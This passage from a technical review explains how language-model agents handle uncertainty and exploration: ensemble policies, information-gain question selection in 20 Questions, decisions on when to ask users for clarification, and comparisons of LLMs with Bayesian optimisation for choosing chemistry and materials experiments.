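Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, do without a separate reward model and make an ensemble of the policy itself. They rely on the fact that a policy trained with a penalty for leaving the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ implies a reward for every response $y$:

$$r_\pi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

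With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become four times as likely has an implied reward 0.14 higher than one whose probability hasn't changed. Policies that assign different probabilities to the same responses therefore imply different rewards.

POETS trains 16 policies on the same responses but weights each response differently for each policy. The weights are random whole numbers with an average of 1, so training for each policy leaves out about 37% of the responses and counts some several times. To generate a response, the agent picks one of the policies at random, which approximates Thompson sampling. The policies share nearly all their parameters and differ only in small matrices at the final layer, so the ensemble takes just 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than a single policy.

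Menet and colleagues tested POETS on tasks that included protein design, mathematics and programming. It needed fewer attempts to learn than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that is equivalent to a POETS ensemble of one. GRPO also settled on early solutions when it reused old data, but POETS did not. Some of this advantage may come from the ensemble's resistance to overfitting rather than from better exploration. They prove a regret bound for exact Thompson sampling with the same penalty, but not for POETS.

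A program scored each response in all these tasks, so the results don't show how POETS would perform with human comparisons. A natural way to adapt it would be to draw the two responses in each comparison from different policies, which would resemble double Thompson sampling without a reward model.

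## Choosing which question to ask

A rater who compares two responses can only tell the learner which is better. An agent talking with a user can ask about almost anything, so it also has to choose what to ask. Questions usually earn no reward themselves and take up the user's time. The standard measure of a question's value is its expected information gain.

### A guessing game with eight animals

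Suppose a player secretly picks one of eight animals, all equally likely, and the agent asks yes-or-no questions. The agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A question that splits the animals four to four removes 1 bit whatever the reply, so three such questions always find the animal. "Is it the zebra?" splits them one to seven. A yes removes all 3 bits but has a probability of only 1/8, and a no removes just 0.19 bits, so the expected gain is

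$$\tfrac18\times 3+\tfrac78\times 0.19\approx 0.54\text{ bits}.$$

Naming one animal at a time takes 4.4 questions on average.

These figures are for a player whose replies are clear and correct. The table also includes a player who gets one reply in ten wrong, and two questions without a clear answer. "Is it big?" has an obvious answer for four of the animals (two yes, two no), but for the other four the player might say either. The player can only guess the answer to "Did it sleep well last night?"

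| Question | Entropy of the reply | Entropy if the animal were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, reliable replies | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Is it the zebra?", reliable replies | 0.54 bits | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| Even split, one reply in ten wrong | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| "Is it big?" | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| "Did it sleep well last night?" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

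As in active learning, the gain from a question is the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the reply, and the rest is aleatoric. An agent that looked only for unpredictable replies would therefore rate the question about sleep as highly as one that splits the possibilities evenly and gets a reliable answer.

### How BED-LLM picks a question

In the animal game, the agent knows all eight possibilities. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply the same calculation where nobody gives the agent a list. Each turn in their version of 20 Questions works like this:

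1. The language model lists about 15 varied hypotheses, such as names of famous people, that should fit the replies so far.
2. The model checks each hypothesis against every earlier reply. A program discards the hypothesis if the model gives any of those replies a probability below 0.2 under it, and weights the rest equally.
3. The model proposes 15 questions that should divide the remaining hypotheses roughly evenly.
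4. For each question and each hypothesis, the model gives the probability of each reply, and a program computes the expected information gain.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest gain and adds the reply to the history.

Each hypothesis serves as a value of the hidden parameter $\theta$. Because the hypotheses are text that fits in a prompt, the method can compare predictions under different values of $\theta$ with a single set of weights.

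Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers for a male celebrity born in the 20th century. The reply to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing who the person was would reduce this to 0.17, so the information gain is 0.80 bits. The reply to a question about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has almost the same entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because knowing someone's name rarely reveals this preference.

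Step 2 filters the hypotheses because models often propose ones that contradict the replies. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male but still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. However, the filter can also eliminate the right answer if the player makes a mistake. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the true animal and 0.1 for another animal, and the player wrongly says no. A Bayesian update would cut the true animal's odds relative to the other by a factor of nine, which a few more questions could reverse. BED-LLM discards the true animal and rejects it again if the model proposes it later.

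### Results in 20 Questions

The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, and a language model answered the questions. The table shows how often the agent found the target by the end of the game, averaged over six models from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o.

| How the agent chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 36% | 28% | 27% |
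| Direct prompting with written reasoning | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Model's own pick from the candidate questions | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| Highest entropy of the reply | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 33% | 29% | 18% |

BED-LLM beat direct prompting with every model on every set of targets, by an average of 40 percentage points in these results (the paper's text gives 37.4). Some of that gap may come from better guesses rather than better questions, because the directly prompted agent also had no filter on its hypotheses.

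The agent that chose questions by the entropy of the reply is a better comparison, since it used the same filter and the same way of proposing questions. Subtracting the aleatoric part of that entropy raised the success rate by 13 points on average, and by 20 points for celebrities. This took no extra model calls, because both terms use the same probabilities. Without the filter, though, BED-LLM did slightly worse than direct prompting, so calculating information gain doesn't help much if the hypotheses are wrong.

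Choudhury and colleagues also tried the calculation in the other direction, by adding each possible reply to the prompt and measuring how much the model's distribution over hypotheses narrowed. The two calculations would agree for an ideal Bayesian, but they did not for these models, and this version identified only 61% of the animals, 39% of the celebrities and 28% of the things. One reason is that the models' guesses were concentrated on a few famous names. This version was also much slower, taking 41 hours for the animals with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for direct prompting.

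In another test, the agent asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by entropy did not improve on direct prompting. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings, most clearly when different models played the agent and the user. A language model gave those ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about real viewers.

A question can have a high information gain and still not help the agent decide. Suppose four of the eight animals are mammals, and the agent only needs to know whether the animal is a mammal. "Is it bigger than a cat?" gains 1 bit about which animal it is, but if two of the four mammals and two of the other four animals are bigger than a cat, the answer gives no information about whether the animal is a mammal. Young (2026) proves a general correction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The agent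 should take the information a reply gives about the hidden quantity and subtract the information the reply would still give about it if the agent already knew what it was trying to predict. In this example both amounts are 1 bit, so the corrected gain is zero.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

In 20 Questions the agent has to ask something. An agent that shops or books flights must first decide whether it needs to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent state two numbers at every step:

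- **Action confidence** is how likely the agent thinks its next action is to help, given how it understands the task.
- **Request uncertainty** is 0 if the request is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't mention, and 1 if critical details are missing.

If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. A single confidence score can't trigger questions this way, because it could be low either when many similar products nearly match a detailed request or when the request lacks details, such as "find me a shirt" with no size or colour.

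The method needs only one response per step and works through an ordinary text interface. But the model writes both numbers itself, without computing them from competing hypotheses. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence doesn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that uses only the step number.

Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on online shopping and household tasks in a text simulation. Half the requests had details removed, such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. The two baselines could also ask, but they stated only one confidence score, which one of them kept in its history. The table averages over the models and includes scores for an agent that always asks. F1 combines the share of questions that were about incomplete requests with the share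 of incomplete requests that led to a question.

| | One score | One score, kept in history | Two numbers | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, F1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Household, F1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Shopping, correct decisions | 32% | 29% | 49% | 50% |
| Household, correct decisions | 58% | 63% | 68% | 50% |
| Shopping, tasks completed | 10% | 8% | 10% | – |
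| Household, tasks completed | 41% | 41% | 37% | – |

The two numbers clearly improve on a single score. In the household tasks, the agents could also tell complete requests from incomplete ones better than chance, but in the shopping tasks they did no better than an agent that always asks. GLM-4.7 made the right decision 72% of the time, but GPT-OSS-120B only 21%, and about three-quarters of its questions were about complete requests. This may be because a bare request for a shirt is easy to satisfy, while a long list of requirements may match nothing in the shop.

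Asking at better times didn't lead to more completed tasks. Across all the benchmarks, the success rate fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two numbers, which could be chance. But for GPT-5.1 on a set of simulated websites, it fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev suggests that the models reason less about the task because they also reason about whether the request is clear.

### Asking the user or checking the world

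An agent can often find missing information with its tools instead of asking the user. If an airline customer asks for a later flight, only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 19,000 cases of missing information in simulated customer service and found that 89% concerned facts about the world that tools could supply.

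The PROUR agent has a model propose five interpretations of the user's goal and estimate the probabilities of the next action under each. Suppose there are two interpretations, and each gives nearly all the probability to a different booking. The disagreement between them is about 1 bit, so the agent asks the user. If both interpretations instead make the same two bookings equally likely, the disagreement is zero, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains within each interpretation. In that case, the agent checks records and policies with read-only tools. It acts when both the disagreement and the uncertainty within interpretations are low.

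In tests on 165 shop and airline tasks, PROUR succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the basic agent and 23.6% for the best earlier method. A model that decided for itself whether to ask, check or act succeeded 25.8% of the time. The 2.4-point gap is small for so few tasks, so the evidence that PROUR's calculation beats the model's own judgment is weak.

Training the part that writes the questions had a larger effect. With a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writing the questions, the success rate was 22.5% before training and 28.2% afterwards. The training reward was the increase in the probability of the user's true goal or of the correct next action. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, use a similar reward for search queries. They explain that rewarding lower entropy would also reward a search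 that makes the model confidently wrong. They also note that expected information gain is never negative for an ideal Bayesian, but that a misleading document can leave a real model more uncertain.

### Does the two-way split suit an agent that can ask?

PROUR's designers call uncertainty about the user's goal aleatoric, although the agent removes it by asking. They say the label is operational and indicates where the information comes from. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects to the same usage in earlier work, because aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible.

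Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problem is the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Their example is the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. Given only the conversation so far, uncertainty about which country the user means is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on an older argument from engineering that such uncertainty is epistemic until the agent stops asking, then becomes aleatoric. On this view, the labels only indicate which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

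One proposal is to treat underspecification as a subject of its own, covering both missing details and doubt about which task the user wants done. More training can't remove it, because only the user has the missing information. It is also common, with one study finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches were ambiguous.

They also point out that researchers define the two terms in conflicting ways. Suppose the data show that an arm's success rate is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum of 1 bit if it means disagreement between plausible models, but near its minimum if it means the number of models that remain plausible. An agent deciding whether to pull the arm needs the first definition, because one pull would reveal which success rate is correct.

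Young's paper gives the most precise reply, which is that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which observations the agent can make. Once those are fixed, the question has a definite answer. Suppose an airline customer says "later", and half of all customers who say this mean later that day while half mean the next day. A million records of other customers would only confirm the even split, but asking this customer one question would remove the whole bit of uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that requires a different source, such as doubt about what this customer means.

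The distinction also affects how to measure uncertainty. If several networks learn from those million records, they will all predict 50%, so their disagreement will be close to zero even though the answer would provide one bit of information. In Young's simulation, where the hidden fact was worth 0.53 bits, disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. BED-LLM and PROUR avoid this failure because they compare hypotheses about the user or the target instead of separately trained networks.

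The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful, particularly in active learning, if authors define them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the split, but it too derives the reducible part from an explicit account of how the data arise. The problem hardly comes up in a bandit, because the rules fix the available observations from the start.

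In a conversation, what the agent can learn by asking also depends on what the user knows. Kirchhof and colleagues note that users may be unable to supply a missing detail. If there is a 50% chance that the airline customer hasn't decided which day to fly and can only reply "I don't know", the expected information gain from asking falls from 1 bit to half a bit.

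## Choosing experiments in chemistry, proteins and materials

A badly chosen laboratory experiment can waste days, so chemists, biologists and materials scientists often let an algorithm choose the next one, usually Bayesian optimisation. A language model could compete with it because the model was trained on text about the chemistry, whereas the algorithm usually starts without that knowledge. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues compared the two and examined how the language models made their choices.

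### Bayesian optimisation

Suppose a chemist has 1,728 possible recipes for a reaction and a budget of 50 experiments to find one with a high yield. Bayesian optimisation works like this:

1. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far. For each untried recipe, it gives a predicted yield $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Use an acquisition function to turn each pair of numbers into a score, and choose the recipe with the highest score.
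3. Run the experiment, add the result to the data and repeat until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes have similar yields. Its $\sigma$ measures epistemic uncertainty, so it is small near recipes that the chemist has tried and large far away from them. UCB can serve as the acquisition function. Another common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe should beat the best result so far, $b$:

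$$\mathrm{EI} = (\mu-b)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-b}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. If the best yield so far is 70%, a recipe with a predicted yield of 72%, give or take 2, has an expected improvement of 2.2 points. A recipe with a predicted yield of 60%, give or take 20, has an expected improvement of 4.0, so the algorithm tries it first. A greedy agent would choose the other one.

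Bayesian optimisation can cope with far more recipes than experiments because each result also says something about similar recipes.

### Seven datasets and three levels of detail

Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets of published measurements, which they used in place of laboratory experiments. Two datasets covered variants of a protein, two covered palladium-catalysed reactions, and the other three covered short peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. The smallest had 301 candidates and the largest about 159,000. Each run had ten rounds of 3, 5 or 10 experiments, and each condition had 15 runs with different random seeds.

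The prompt came in three versions. The default version gave the ingredients' real names and chemical properties. The alias version kept most of the properties but replaced the names with labels like "ligand4". The blind version removed all the chemistry, so a recipe became a combination of, say, a plant, a vehicle and an animal.

The models ran with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and as agents with a statistical tool. The tool fitted the same surrogate model as the statistical baselines and returned a ranked list of untried candidates with their predicted values and uncertainties. In further runs, the agent could use the tool but could not see the history of earlier experiments.

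### Performance

The score depends on how quickly a run finds good candidates, with 0 for random selection and 1 for the best statistical method on that dataset. The 95% confidence interval for the reasoning models' average score was 0.66 to 0.82 with the default prompt and 0.63 to 0.77 with the blind prompt. The models are therefore much better than chance even when they know nothing about the task, and most of their performance doesn't come from chemical knowledge.

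No configuration decisively beat the average of the statistical methods across all the datasets. But with the default prompt, the models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides. The set-up gave the models a small advantage, since they chose their own first batch while the statistical methods drew theirs at random.

The chemical information in the default prompt was worth about one batch of experiments compared with the blind prompt, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. The interval is wide partly because the information sometimes hurt performance. In one of the palladium reactions, the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal) is the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose it in 48.5% of its selections with the blind prompt but only 5.6% with the default prompt, where it chose the well-known ligand X-Phos 63.3% of the time. As with the tank top in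 the clothing task, a name steered the model away from the best option. GPT-5.4's reasoning often described CgMe-PPh as potentially valuable to explore, but the model then picked something else.

Akke and colleagues dropped an eighth dataset, on perovskites, because every model proposed one of the three best candidates in its first batch. This stopped when they hid the names, which suggests that the models had memorised the answers.

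### Splitting choices into value and uncertainty

To see what drove the choices, Akke and colleagues fitted one Gaussian process to the results available at each step. They then modelled the probability that an agent picks candidate $x$ as

$$P(x) \propto \exp\big(V\mu(x)+U\sigma(x)\big),$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. An agent with a high $V$ prefers candidates with high predicted values, and an agent with a high $U$ prefers uncertain ones. They estimated $V$ and $U$ by comparing the agent's actual choices with random untried candidates.

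For reasoning models, $V$ was a little over 2 and $U$ was close to −3. If two candidates had the same predicted value and one was a standard deviation more uncertain, the models were only about a twentieth as likely to pick the uncertain one. Every statistical method that uses predictions, including a greedy one, had a higher $U$. Only directed evolution, which randomly changes one component of the best candidate so far, had a comparable $U$.

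The models also stayed close to what they had already tried. Novelty is the share of a candidate's components that differ from the most similar candidate already tried. Changing only the solvent in a previously tried five-ingredient recipe, for example, gives a novelty of at most 0.2. The reasoning models' choices scored about 0.3 lower on novelty than random untried candidates, while a greedy algorithm's choices scored 0.25 lower and UCB's scored 0.15 lower.

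### Exploring in words and in practice

Even so, the models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, and they usually acted on what they had written. Akke and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the hypotheses from each trace. When a model proposed exploring certain ingredients, its next batch included at least one of them 94% of the time.

The same judge scored how exploratory each trace was. For reasoning models, this score did not correlate with the novelty of the batch or with how rarely the model had used the batch's components before. It correlated only weakly with the number of new components in the batch. A model might write that it will explore a new solvent and then put that solvent into the best recipe so far. This follows the stated plan, but the new recipe is very similar to one the model has already tried.

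The model has difficulty finding an informative experiment, which Akke and colleagues call a competence gap. This differs from the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in bandits, because here the model's plan and action match. To test the idea, Akke and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to consider every candidate and think about reducing uncertainty. It had almost no effect. A similar instruction greatly increased exploration in *Semantic Bandits*, but with three arms it is obvious what exploring means.

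The table gives 95% intervals for results with the blind prompt. Rows that begin with "+" give the change from the row above. The last two rows cover only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

| Configuration | Performance | $U$ | Novelty relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.63 to 0.77 | −2.94 to −2.60 | −0.32 to −0.24 |
| + instruction to explore | −0.01 to +0.04 | +0.04 to +0.44 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
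| Reasoning with tool | 0.60 to 0.82 | −2.09 to −1.59 | −0.32 to −0.20 |
| + history removed | −0.02 to +0.05 | +0.48 to +1.40 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Across all models and prompts, the tool closed about half the gap in $U$ between the reasoning models and the uncertainty-based methods. Also removing the history raised $U$ to about Thompson sampling's level. Novelty changed less and stayed below UCB's.

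The extra exploration didn't clearly improve performance, possibly because ten rounds leave little time to benefit from it. It might also help only on some datasets. Removing the history seemed to help more where UCB outperformed directed evolution, as one would expect, but with only seven datasets the correlation could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.96.

### How far should beliefs move?

A model could stay close to earlier candidates because it gives too much weight to its initial beliefs or to a few results. In earlier experiments cited by Akke and colleagues, He and colleagues found that models drifted back to their initial beliefs when they reasoned about forecasts without new data. Other earlier experiments found that models overreacted to weak evidence in abstract card-drawing tasks.

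To measure beliefs, GPT-5-mini read each trace and estimated the probability that the model assigned to each option, such as each ligand, being part of the best candidate. Two tests then compared the changes in these probabilities with those of a Bayesian. Write $\pi_t$ for the list of probabilities after round $t$, and define

$$\text{movement}=\sum_t\lVert\pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{uncertainty}=1-\sum_v\pi_{t,v}^2 .$$

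For a Bayesian, the total movement in beliefs equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty. Suppose a model gives each of two ligands a 50% chance, so its uncertainty is 0.5. If a result moves the chances to 60% and 40%, the movement is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$, and the uncertainty also falls by 0.02. But if one result moves them to 90% and 10% and the next moves them back to 50% each, the total movement is 0.64 and the uncertainty hasn't fallen. A Bayesian's beliefs can swing like this occasionally, but a model whose beliefs do so regularly is overreacting.

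The other test uses the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian can't predict which way its beliefs will change next. It fits a line to the change in each probability against its current value. A negative slope means high probabilities tend to fall again and low ones to rise, a sign of overreaction. A positive slope means the model's existing beliefs keep getting stronger, a sign of entrenchment.

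Both tests go wrong if the judge misreads the traces. If a model's belief stays at 50% and the judge reads 60%, 45% and 55%, the belief seems to jump about, and high readings tend to come before falls. With an error variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the apparent movement grows by $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ per step, and the slope for a perfect Bayesian becomes

$$-\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{belief})+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

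instead of zero. Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the belief from one round earlier, whose reading error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. For movement, they estimate the error from how often consecutive changes reverse each other, and subtract it. On a simulated Bayesian with noisy readings, the correction moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. Neither corrected figure differs significantly from zero.

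After the correction, the language models still overreacted on every dataset and with every prompt version tested. The first results moved their beliefs about three times as much as later ones. This is good evidence against entrenchment, though the correction assumes that the judge's errors in different rounds are independent. If errors persisted for a round or two and then faded, the correction would remove only some of the bias towards finding overreaction.

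It is also unclear whether the judge measured beliefs about what is best or interest in what to try next. If a model tested one ligand after another, its beliefs would appear to change every round even if its view of each ligand were stable. Akke and colleagues got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the choices alone, but this concern applies even more to that method. However, 35% of batches left out an option that the judge rated most likely to be best, so the judge wasn't just copying the final selection.

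### Why do the models stay close to earlier candidates?

Akke and colleagues attribute their results to what they call context-stickiness, meaning that the models reason from the candidates listed in the prompt and can't go far beyond them.

Knowledge of chemistry can explain only a small part of the low $U$, because $U$ was nearly as low with the blind prompt, which gave the model no information about the chemistry. A chemist may be confident that a recipe will fail even though nobody has tried anything like it, while a Gaussian process would assign it high uncertainty. A language model with the same knowledge could skip that recipe and get a low $U$ without avoiding uncertainty.

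It is harder to tell whether the models avoid uncertain candidates or just prefer familiar ones. A Gaussian process is least certain far from past data, so any agent that makes small changes to earlier candidates will get a low $U$. Directed evolution, for example, makes such changes without estimating uncertainty. The low $U$ and the low novelty are therefore largely the same finding.

Removing the history is the most direct test of context-stickiness, but it also shifts some of the exploration to the tool, because the agent can then learn from past results only through the tool's ranked lists. This resembles the delegation task in which a calculator supplied the UCB scores. Akke and colleagues argue that the change isn't purely mechanical, because the agent's stated exploration also matched its actual exploration better without the history. But the model chooses the tool's acquisition function,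 so a model that writes about exploring could simply select UCB. A cleaner test would keep the results in the prompt but present them differently, for instance as averages per ingredient alongside a list of untried recipes. Karim and Keon found that listing untried candidates reduced repetition in their protein task.

### Results that don't seem to matter

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, concluded nearly the opposite, that language models ignore experimental results. They used an existing agent that searches more than 18,000 genes for those that affect a cell in a particular way, such as changing how much of an immune protein it makes. The agent tests 128 genes in each of five rounds. In some runs, they shuffled the results in the prompt, so that each gene appeared with another gene's outcome.

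Shuffling the results didn't reduce the number of relevant genes the models found. Averaged over five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 53 with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones, Llama-3.1-8B found 37 and 39, and Qwen2-7B found 28 and 30. The true results could have helped, because linear UCB or a Gaussian process, using the Llama and Qwen models' own embeddings of the genes, did better than the agent in nine of ten comparisons.

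Akke and colleagues suggest that shuffling leaves the list of tested genes unchanged, so a model that stays close to that list may search in much the same places with true or shuffled results. More simply, the two findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues counted how many relevant genes the agent found, and a model can react strongly to results without finding more relevant genes. Comparing the genes the agent chose after seeing true results with those it chose after seeing shuffled ones would show whether it ignored the results or misused them. The models and tasks in the two studies also differ a lot, since Gupta and colleagues used older models and much larger batches.

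### Choosing from a complete list

A model that sees every candidate doesn't have to think of new combinations. Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, gave five open-weight models with reasoning switched off the results so far and a complete list of untested materials. The models picked one material at a time until they found the best. The table shows how many picks three of the models needed, averaged over 25 starting points. Kerr rotation and coercivity are magnetic properties, and electrostrain is how much a material deforms in an electric field.

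| Method | Kerr rotation (921 candidates) | Coercivity (921) | Steel strength (312) | Electrostrain (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 462 | 448 | 159 | 40 |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 8 | 92 | 43 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 210 | 44 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 195 | 48 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 111 | 236 | 88 | 14 |

Every model beat random choice on every task, but the Gaussian process was best on three of the four. On the fourth, electrostrain, it needed 18 picks with only each material's composition as input, and 37 with seven other properties added. The language models had all of these inputs.

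Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with exploration. On the steel task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never picked a candidate beyond the first 100 in the list, although the order was random. Demir and colleagues also ran knockout tournaments, in which the model compared at most 20 candidates at a time. The tournaments cut DeepSeek's average from 111 picks to 17 for Kerr rotation and from 88 to 33 for steel, but they made Gemma worse on coercivity, raising its average from 210 to 390.

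The models could optimise without information about what the numbers meant, as in the blind runs of Akke and colleagues. With element names and the task description removed, nine of the ten combinations of model and method still beat random choice on steel. Restoring the information lowered the average number of picks in eight of the ten.

Demir and colleagues also worked out which UCB exploration constant would best explain each choice. Gemma's constant fluctuated a lot and looked more like the one for random choice than the one for expected improvement. This differs from the cautious pattern that Akke and colleagues found, perhaps because distant candidates are as easy to pick from a list as nearby ones. The models and tasks also differ, so the list may not be the cause.

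### When language models beat the statistical methods

In *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models*, Wang, Espinosa Castañeda and colleagues (2025) used the same steel data and reported that a language model clearly outperformed statistical methods. The model describes an experiment, and a second model matches the description to the most similar untested candidate. With concise prompts, even the slowest run found the best steel after testing 18% of the candidates, or about 56. The statistical methods needed 38% to 81%.

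The second range covers the worst cases over five seeds and many UCB settings, including a purely greedy one. With well-chosen settings the gap was smaller. The Gaussian process's average of 43 picks in the table above is 14% of the pool. Rewriting the data as descriptive reports raised the model's own worst case from 18% to 55%. When Demir and colleagues tried a similar method with open-weight models, it took an average of 49 picks with Gemma and 124 with Qwen3.5-27B. They used the same model for matching instead of a specialised one, which may have hurt performance.

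The best evidence for the method comes from an unpublished dataset on membranes, whose answers the models can't have memorised. On this dataset, the descriptive reports helped, and the language model found the best candidate faster than every statistical method. Wang and colleagues also report that their method searches more broadly, which they measured by adding up the distances between successive choices, but an agent that jumps back and forth between two familiar regions would also score highly on that measure.

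A larger comparison also favours language models. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, tested 18 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on six reaction datasets, with 20 runs each. The best models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal, and several did much better on the two hardest of those. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, which had conflicting repeat measurements and involved a trade-off between two products. Models that kept proposing experiments they had already run did badly.

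Memorization may account for part of this, since MacKnight and colleagues let the models see the names of the ingredients. They point out that the models also did well on a recently published dataset, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out memorization of the others. Two of their datasets cover the Suzuki reaction, which Akke and colleagues avoided because their models seemed to have too much prior information about it. Even random sampling almost solved one of those two datasets.

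MacKnight and colleagues also found that language models explored more than Bayesian optimisation, as measured by the entropy of the ingredients each run used. But a run can have high entropy even when each recipe differs only slightly from the previous one. Suppose each recipe combines one of four ligands with one of four solvents. The sequence of (ligand, solvent) pairs (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), (4,3), (4,4), (1,4) uses every ligand and every solvent twice, which gives the highest possible entropy, yet only one ingredient changes at each step.

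That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the other experiment also introduced fewer new ingredients than random choice would. MacKnight and colleagues also ran different reactions and compared the models with Bayesian optimisation, which tends to settle on a few good ingredients. In any case, entropy doesn't show whether a model explores where it is most uncertain, since random choice would also produce high entropy.

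### Dividing the work

Akke and colleagues conclude that designers should separate a model's background knowledge from the choice of experiment. Gupta and colleagues did this by having the model name about five promising genes per round and a program fill the batch with the most similar untested genes. With Claude 4 Sonnet, this method found 179 relevant genes on one dataset, while a Gaussian process found 139 and linear UCB found 110. Replacing the model's suggestions with random genes reduced the total to 76, so the model's knowledge mattered. On another dataset, however, the method found only 47 relevant genes, while linear UCB found 87. Because the program doesn't estimate uncertainty, the search can stay near the model's first suggestions.

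Other designs keep the acquisition function. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) has the model set explicit weights on exploration and exploitation, so people can see how it balances them. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models combined with Bayesian optimisation beat Bayesian optimisation alone, especially when the model's hypotheses guided the first experiments. In some settings, though, the language model did as well or better without Bayesian optimisation.

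The order in which a Gaussian process and a language model are used to select candidates may matter. Demir and colleagues used a Gaussian process to shortlist the 2 to 16 candidates with the highest expected improvement, then asked a language model to pick from them. The language model's picks were no better than random picks from the same shortlist.
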